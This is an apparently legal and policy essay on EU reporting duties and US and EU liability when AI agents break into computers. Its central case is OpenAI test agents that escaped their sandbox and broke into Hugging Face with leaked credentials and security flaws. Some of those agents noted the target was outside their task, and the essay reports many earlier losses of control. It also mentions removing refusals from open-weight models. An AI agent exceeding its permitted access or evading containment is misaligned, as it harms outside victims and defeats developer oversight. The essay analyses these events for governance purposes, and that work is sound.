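Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the attack was reportable but warn that future attacks may not be. Herbosch sits on the Scientific Panel. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the attack probably wasn't reportable, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market and the reporting duty applies to models already on the market. OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack anyway.

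The answer may depend on which model each agent was running. Küsters's argument is strong for the research model, which OpenAI didn't plan to release, but weaker for the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI had already put that model on the European market. Article 55 also requires developers to reduce risks from a model's "development", which suggests that lawmakers meant to cover at least some of what happens before release.

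The exemption doesn't cover testing in "real world conditions", but that probably doesn't decide whether OpenAI's testing was exempt, because the Act uses the phrase for deliberate trials outside a laboratory and OpenAI intended to keep its agents in a sandbox.

It would make little sense for the duty to depend on which model the agents used, since the harm to Hugging Face was the same regardless and developers often run their most dangerous tests before release. Küsters wants the Commission to explain, in the Code of Practice or separate guidance, how companies should report accidents during such tests. He compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

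If the AI Office does receive detailed reports, they could help other countries too. Arnold and Llerena point out that the Act lets the EU share confidential information with foreign governments that agree to protect it.

### Open-weight models

The Act exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk. A developer that offers a powerful open-weight model in Europe, wherever it is based, therefore has to test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. This gives the EU some power over Chinese developers, although they could respond by leaving the European market.

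These duties are most useful before publication, since an order to withdraw a model doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded. Commission guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so a criminal who did it would probably have no duties as a provider, and would be unlikely to comply with them anyway.

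If DeepSeek offers a model with systemic risk in Europe, the AI Office could also press the company to monitor its own hosted service. Such monitoring might have helped in the Zhuhai campaign, in which the attacker's agent sent its requests to DeepSeek.

### The military exemption

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems made or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private contractor builds them. An intelligence agency's custom hacking agent is therefore exempt from the Act's rules on testing and incident reporting. Csernatoni and Pawlak warn that some of the most important autonomous hacking tools may be developed for these purposes.

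The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. Claude is a general commercial product, so Anthropic would still have duties under the Act if foreign spies misused it as GTG-1002 did.

The bigger danger is that a government loses control of its own tool. In 2017 the WannaCry attack, which used a hacking technique leaked from the NSA, disrupted British hospitals. If something similar happened with an exempt AI agent, the Act would not require the agency to tell the AI Office.

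### Duties for victims and software makers

The NIS2 Directive requires organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, health, water and public administration, to manage their cybersecurity risks and report significant incidents to national authorities. The reporting duty does not depend on which AI model an attacker uses. The directive generally applies to medium-sized and large organisations, so many small clinics and local suppliers are exempt. Banks and other financial firms have similar duties under a separate law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act.

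The Cyber Resilience Act applies to makers of hardware and software. From December 2027, they will have to design products securely and fix flaws throughout a product's support period. Their reporting duties began in September 2026.

| Rules | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act's Code of Practice | AI developers that have signed it | A serious incident involving their model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
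| NIS2 Directive | Organisations in critical sectors | An incident that seriously disrupts their services or harms others | 24 hours, with more detail within 72 hours |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of hardware and software | A flaw that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | 24 hours, with more detail within 72 hours |

The two cybersecurity laws are much more useful than the AI Act against an attacker who runs a downloaded model, because they don't rely on the model's developer noticing anything. A hospital's report can lead the authorities to warn other hospitals, and a software maker's report can alert users before a patch is ready.

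But authorities may not learn that the intruder was an agent. A NIS2 early warning must indicate whether someone may have acted maliciously, but not whether they used AI. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty also leaves out flaws that nobody has exploited. It would not cover the more than 400 flaws that OpenAI's researchers found in one operating system unless attackers started using them.

The NIS2 Directive works only if national governments turn it into law and enforce it. In July 2026, almost two years after the deadline, the Commission was still calling on them to do so "as a matter of urgency".

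The Commission's action plan also offers defenders practical help. Under a pilot scheme, companies and public bodies would provide staff or AI tools to the maintainers of important open-source software. The Commission is also preparing guidance on how AI companies should give European organisations access to models with advanced hacking abilities, though it won't oblige them to do so. The guidance will include contingency plans in case a foreign government cuts off access, as the United States did in June.

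The Commission proposed further changes in its Cybersecurity Package of January 2026, which focuses on supply chains, crisis coordination and critical infrastructure. Csernatoni and Pawlak welcome the package but think it is based on older threats, such as insecure components, foreign suppliers and attacks from outside a network. It is less useful when someone manipulates an agent that an organisation has already allowed into its systems.

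### The case for rules on running agents

Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that EU law focuses too much on approving products and checking organisations, and too little on what agents do once they are running. Conventional software usually behaves the same after a test as during it, but an agent's behaviour may change when it gets a new tool, reads a malicious email or works in an unfamiliar environment.

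One example is Microsoft's 365 Copilot Chat, which customers had given access to their mailboxes. For weeks, a bug caused it to summarise confidential emails despite rules meant to prevent this. This happened without anyone breaking in.

It can also be hard to tell who is responsible for an agent. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agent accounts in early 2026 but only about 17,000 human operators, or nearly 90 agents each on average. A database error then exposed 1.5 million access tokens, which might have let anyone who obtained them act as somebody else's agent.

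Csernatoni and Pawlak propose that organisations log what their agents do, limit what the agents can access, and monitor them while they run. They also want shared channels for reporting anomalous behaviour and a way to suspend an agent that becomes dangerous. National cyber response teams and industry groups would share the reports, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would coordinate the work.

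The criticism is somewhat overstated, because the AI Act already contains similar rules for high-risk systems. Such systems must record events automatically and allow a person to stop them. Organisations that use them must monitor them, keep the logs for at least six months and suspend use if a serious risk appears. But the EU has postponed these duties, and they wouldn't normally apply to an office assistant or a programming agent. Extending them to any agent with access to sensitive systems would be simpler than inventing new rules.

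The reporting proposal needs more work because "anomalous" could describe anything from a failed login to an attack on another company, and response teams can't investigate every odd action by millions of agents. Csernatoni and Pawlak recognise the need for common standards to classify failures. Requiring reports only when an agent exceeds its permissions or reaches somebody else's system would produce fewer and more useful reports.

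### Would these rules stop an attacker?

Attackers won't keep logs for the authorities or limit an agent's permissions just because a regulation requires it, so most of the proposals would work against them only through the organisations they target or the companies whose services they use.

| Proposal | An organisation's own agent goes wrong or is hijacked | Attack through a hosted model | Attack with a downloaded model on private hardware |
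|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of agents' actions | Help staff trace and repair the damage | The provider's records may help; the attacker's won't be available | No access to the attacker's logs |
| Limits on permissions | Reduce what the agent can reach | Don't restrict the attacker's agent | Don't restrict the attacker's agent |
| Reports of anomalous behaviour | Warn others that use the same agent | Can warn the provider and other targets | Can warn other targets |
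| Power to suspend an agent | Stops it | Works if the provider can identify the account | No effect |

The proposals would do most to prevent accidents like the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was running its own agents, so tighter limits on network access and a duty to suspend the test after the first warnings might have prevented the break-in. Logs alone would not have been enough, since OpenAI recorded the agents' reasoning but nobody was monitoring it. The rules would also have to cover internal tests, where the AI Act has a gap.

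Limiting an agent's permissions could also protect an organisation if an attacker hijacks the agent. For example, an attacker who hijacked a hospital's agent could only use it to submit insurance claims if that was all the agent was permitted to do. These limits would not apply to an attacker who used a separate agent and a stolen administrator's password.

Csernatoni and Pawlak also propose a measure that would affect attackers more directly. They want oversight of the services that hostile agents depend on, such as model APIs, cloud computing, hosting and payments, along with clear legal authority to cut attackers off from them. Even someone who runs a model at home may rent servers to reach victims or hide their location. But Csernatoni and Pawlak don't specify who should have this authority or how much evidence its use would require.

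## Who is legally responsible when an AI agent breaks in?

Hacking law and negligence law are much older than the AI laws. Unlike the American AI laws, they provide for imprisoning a person who breaks in and compensating the victim. Whether they apply depends mainly on what the people involved intended.

### When a person directs the agent

The main federal hacking law in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Its broadest provision covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information that way. Someone who sends an agent to break in fits this description just as much as someone who types the commands. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* compares sending an agent to ordering a dog to attack someone, where only the owner can form a criminal intent.

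An attacker doesn't have to choose the victim to be legally responsible. The hacker in Zhuhai let an agent pick its targets but still wanted it to enter other people's computers, and the CFAA also punishes failed attempts. The case would be harder if a trader asked an agent for a rival's unpublished prices, without saying how to get them, and the agent broke into the rival's server. Prosecutors would need evidence that the trader expected the break-in, such as records of earlier ones. According to the headline of Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that an AI agent can't break hacking law but its user might.

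The company that supplied the model is unlikely to be criminally liable as an accomplice. According to Just Security, an accomplice has to take part in a crime deliberately, and negligence or mere knowledge of the crime isn't enough. Anthropic therefore didn't become an accomplice of GTG-1002 by failing to notice the first attacks.

Federal prosecutors already have orders to give these cases priority, but finding the attackers and bringing them to court is hard. Anthropic believes that GTG-1002 worked for the Chinese state, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China. If the attacker runs a downloaded model, investigators have no records from a model provider and may have to trace the attacker through rented servers, payments and mistakes.

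### When nobody asked for the break-in

*Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. The attack on Hugging Face shows how important that assumption is.

| Words in the CFAA | What happened in July | Does it fit OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|
| "Whoever" | The law covers companies as well as people, but not software | Yes |
| "accesses a computer" | Agents on OpenAI's machines ran commands on Hugging Face's servers | Yes, if the agents' actions count as OpenAI's |
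| "without authorization" | The agents used stolen credentials and security flaws | Yes |
| "obtains" information | The agents copied private code and data | Yes |
| "intentionally" | Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face | Probably not |

In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in this provision so that the law wouldn't punish careless or mistaken access.

A company's criminal guilt normally "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*. Many of OpenAI's agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task. If an employee had written that before breaking in, it would be strong evidence of criminal intent, but treating a model's reasoning as the company's intent would be a new legal step.

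Prosecutors could instead argue that OpenAI's staff were wilfully blind, meaning they believed an attack was very likely and deliberately avoided finding out. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" of agents escaping and misusing other organisations' resources. This might support a claim of wilful blindness if staff ignored the signs, but not if they missed them through carelessness.

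One provision of the CFAA punishes a person who "recklessly causes damage", but only if that person first entered the computer intentionally and without permission.

Victims can sue under the CFAA too, usually if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. But they have to prove the same violation, including intent, and the act rules out claims for negligent software design. Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that some legal experts therefore think any criminal case would face an extremely high burden. Mills (2026) reported in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that prosecutors had not filed any criminal charges by mid-October.

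European law has much the same gap. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish illegal access to computers, but only when it is intentional.

### The California lawsuits

California's hacking law is somewhat broader. It covers anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, relied on this law when it sued OpenAI on 29 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST also cites a state law, in force since January, that stops defendants from arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm".

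That law prevents OpenAI from excusing itself by blaming the agents, but LASST still has to show that OpenAI knowingly caused the access. OpenAI could say that it didn't know.

LASST also has to show that it suffered an injury of its own, since Hugging Face hasn't sued. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so LASST's argument has some chance. LASST is asking for a court order, not damages. The order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers without permission, directly or through its agents. It might not prevent another accident, because OpenAI could again say it hadn't known. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

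The Attorney General accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices, including misleading the public about its safeguards, and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for something that unreasonably endangers or disrupts the community. The case doesn't depend on proving that anyone at the company wanted the break-in or knew about it. According to the complaint, the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

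Farrell (2026), in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*, reports that the state wants the court to change OpenAI's practices and impose financial penalties. The state's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, OpenAI would pay at most only $200,000 for them, although the court could count misleading statements to customers separately. An order to change how OpenAI runs its tests would probably matter more than the fine.

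OpenAI's spokesman said the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That may be a reason to sue other companies too, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was careful.

### Negligence

A negligence claim requires the victim to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a kind of harm the law compensates. The victim doesn't have to prove intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that state courts could apply these old principles to AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

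Neil Chilson argues that people designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials and set the goals. A court can examine each of these choices separately. Hugging Face could cite the unmonitored tests and the restart on 7 July to make a strong argument that a careful company would have acted differently.

American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. If B is the cost, P the probability of harm without the precaution and L the size of the loss, a company is careless if it does nothing when:

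B < P × L

Suppose that monitoring a series of tests costs $200,000 and would prevent a break-in that otherwise has a 5% chance of happening and would cost outsiders $10 million. The expected harm is $500,000, which is more than the monitoring costs, so a company that skipped the monitoring would be negligent. The probability of a break-in is hard to estimate, though it gets easier after an agent has escaped once.

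Bot Mutiny reports that, according to the LASST complaint, the agents used leaked Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI could argue in a negligence case that Hugging Face was partly at fault and should receive less compensation. Hugging Face would face a bigger problem, because courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in such cases. This rule would not apply if an agent's attack injured a patient, but Hugging Face's main costs were probably staff time, investigation and replacing credentials, and it might not recover them.

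Ohm also encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability, which would make a developer pay even if it had been careful. Another option is Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

New EU product liability rules will apply a form of strict liability to software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026. Victims will have to prove that a defect caused their harm, but not that anyone was careless. Only individuals can claim, mainly for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so a company like Hugging Face could not use the rules. They also would not cover a research model that never went on the market.

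Negligence is a weaker basis for suing a provider over a customer's attack, because a criminal chose to attack. A victim might still have a case if the provider ignored clear warnings, such as by leaving a key active after its owner reported it stolen. If the attacker used a downloaded model, the developer had no chance to intervene, and the victim would have to argue that publishing the model was itself careless.

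### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill on 1 October to close the gap in the CFAA. It would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

Two days earlier, Hawley said that AI companies would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. The bill would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies, and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. The headline of Murphy's press release, published by Targeted News Service, contains a threat of "prison time" for developers who don't prioritise safety. These descriptions don't make clear whether recklessness alone could send someone to prison or would only allow victims to sue.

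Recklessness falls between negligence and intent. It usually means knowing about a serious risk and taking it without good reason, whereas a negligent person may not have noticed the risk. Above the Law, a legal news site, argues that OpenAI's test wasn't criminally reckless. It compares switching off the safeguards to removing the brakes for a crash test, and points out that OpenAI meant to keep the model contained. This is persuasive for the first run but less so for the restart on 7 July, when the company knew that its containment had failed, although staff may honestly have believed that they had fixed it.

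The bill could therefore treat similar accidents differently. The configuration errors behind Anthropic's incidents look careless but not reckless, so the victims would probably still have to rely on negligence claims.

| Legal route | Who can use it | What they must show | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA | Federal prosecutors; victims with large enough losses | Intentional access | Prison or fines; damages for victims |
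| California hacking law | Prosecutors; victims | Knowingly accessing a computer or causing the access | Prison or fines; damages for victims |
| Negligence | Victims | Lack of reasonable care | Damages |
| Public nuisance | Mainly public officials | Unreasonable danger to the public | Court orders |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Prosecutors and civil claimants | Reckless design or deployment, at least for some claims | Criminal penalties and civil liability |

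A person who deliberately uses an AI agent to attack a computer is already guilty under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), so the bill would add most to the law in cases where an agent breaks in by accident. It hasn't become law and, like the other federal bills, may lapse in January.

### Supplying hacking tools

Another way to hold developers responsible is to treat their models as hacking tools. The Budapest Convention, an international cybercrime treaty from 2001, requires its members to punish people who make, sell or distribute programs for breaking into computers. The EU's 2013 directive contains a similar offence.

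Both apply only if the program is "designed or adapted primarily" for computer crime and the supplier intends someone to use it for that. The convention also specifically protects tools for "authorised testing or protection of a computer system".

Claude and GPT-6 Astra don't meet the first condition because people use them mostly for other things. GPT-5.6-Cyber comes closer to meeting it because OpenAI trained it to help with attacks, but OpenAI intended it for vetted security testers. Even ARTEX began as a tool for penetration tests, so a prosecutor would need evidence that its developer meant it for criminals.

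The offence is much more useful against people who sell tools to criminals. Csernatoni and Pawlak mention WormGPT, a language model made for malicious use. Someone who removed the refusals from an open-weight model and advertised it as a way to rob companies would probably satisfy both conditions. The offence also covers passwords and access codes, so it could apply to someone who sells stolen API keys for use in attacks.

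Lawmakers could broaden the offence by relaxing the requirement of intent, as Britain has done for suppliers. Its Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to supply a tool "believing that it is likely to be used" for hacking. That wording could worry anyone who publishes a penetration-testing tool, because criminals adopt most of the good ones. It still may not cover carelessness. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, identifies a possible gap in British law for companies that negligently or recklessly release a harmful system.

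### When a state runs the agent

A country can break international law even if no individual is convicted of a crime. It is responsible for what its army and intelligence services do, even when officials exceed their orders. By the same reasoning, if one of these services runs an AI agent, the government would find it hard to escape responsibility by saying that the agent exceeded its instructions.

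Governments often use private hackers, but a country is legally responsible for their actions only if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. In a 1986 case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice required "effective control" of the specific operations and decided that money, training and weapons weren't enough. AI agents could make a government's instructions, direction or control harder to prove. For example, an official might give a contractor a broad goal, and the contractor might pass it to an agent that chooses the victim.

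The victim's country also has to show that the attack broke an international rule. Shutting down hospitals would be a fairly clear violation. Spying is less clear, because no general treaty bans it and countries disagree about whether copying data from a foreign network violates sovereignty. GTG-1002 was a spying campaign, so even solid proof that China was behind it might not settle whether China had broken international law.

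That proof is hard to get, and MITRE is less certain than Anthropic about who was responsible. Csernatoni and Pawlak warn that agents can also produce false signals that make it harder to identify who is behind an attack. A government that retaliates based on such evidence might punish the wrong country.

Enforcement is weak as well. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both countries have accepted its authority, and sovereign immunity usually prevents victims from suing a foreign government in American courts. The remaining options include imposing sanctions, expelling diplomats and charging individual hackers, who can avoid arrest by staying in their home country.

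The CFAA exempts lawfully authorised activities of American intelligence agencies. Just Security warns that losing control of an agent built to attack real targets could be much more dangerous than the Hugging Face incident, because it could lead to a conflict between states.

### Would liability make companies more careful?

Senators who want stricter rules argue that penalties would give AI companies more reason to prevent attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. This makes sense for accidents during testing, because the developer controls the test but outsiders suffer much of the harm when it goes wrong.

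But a company pays damages only if the victim discovers who attacked it and wins its case. In the earlier example, a company could spend $200,000 on monitoring to avoid an expected loss of $500,000. If victims identify the attacker and win only one time in four, the expected loss without monitoring falls to $125,000, and the company saves money by not monitoring. This is a realistic concern, because two of Anthropic's victims hadn't noticed the break-ins until Anthropic contacted them. Liability therefore works much better alongside compulsory monitoring and incident reports.

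Making "reckless deployment" a crime could also discourage useful security research. A tester whose agent accidentally accessed the wrong server might have to prove that the test had been reasonable. The Justice Department has said since 2022 that it won't prosecute researchers who act in good faith, but this is only a policy and doesn't stop private lawsuits. Smaller evaluation firms might stop running the hardest tests, which are most likely to reveal dangerous abilities. Congress could reduce this risk by protecting testers who isolate and monitor their agents to an agreed standard and stop promptly when something goes wrong.

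Open-weight models are harder to deal with because a developer might face claims for years over attacks by strangers using copies it can't withdraw. Large companies could buy insurance, but a university or small company might decide not to publish. American courts would also struggle to collect money from Chinese developers. It would be fairer to judge developers on what they knew and tested before publication than to make them pay for every later crime.

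The strongest objection is that companies may become less honest about their accidents. Other companies' lawyers have probably noticed that much of LASST's complaint comes from OpenAI's own technical report and the METR investigation that OpenAI invited. California accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, a "smattering" of public information and redacted messages, according to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

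Aviation offers a partial solution. American law bars people from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but victims can still sue and gather their own evidence. Congress could give similar protection to reports that AI companies send to a safety agency. It could also reduce penalties for companies that disclose accidents promptly and increase them for companies that conceal them. A company that lost control of an agent would then have a reason to warn the victim before the company's lawyers knew how much the accident might cost.
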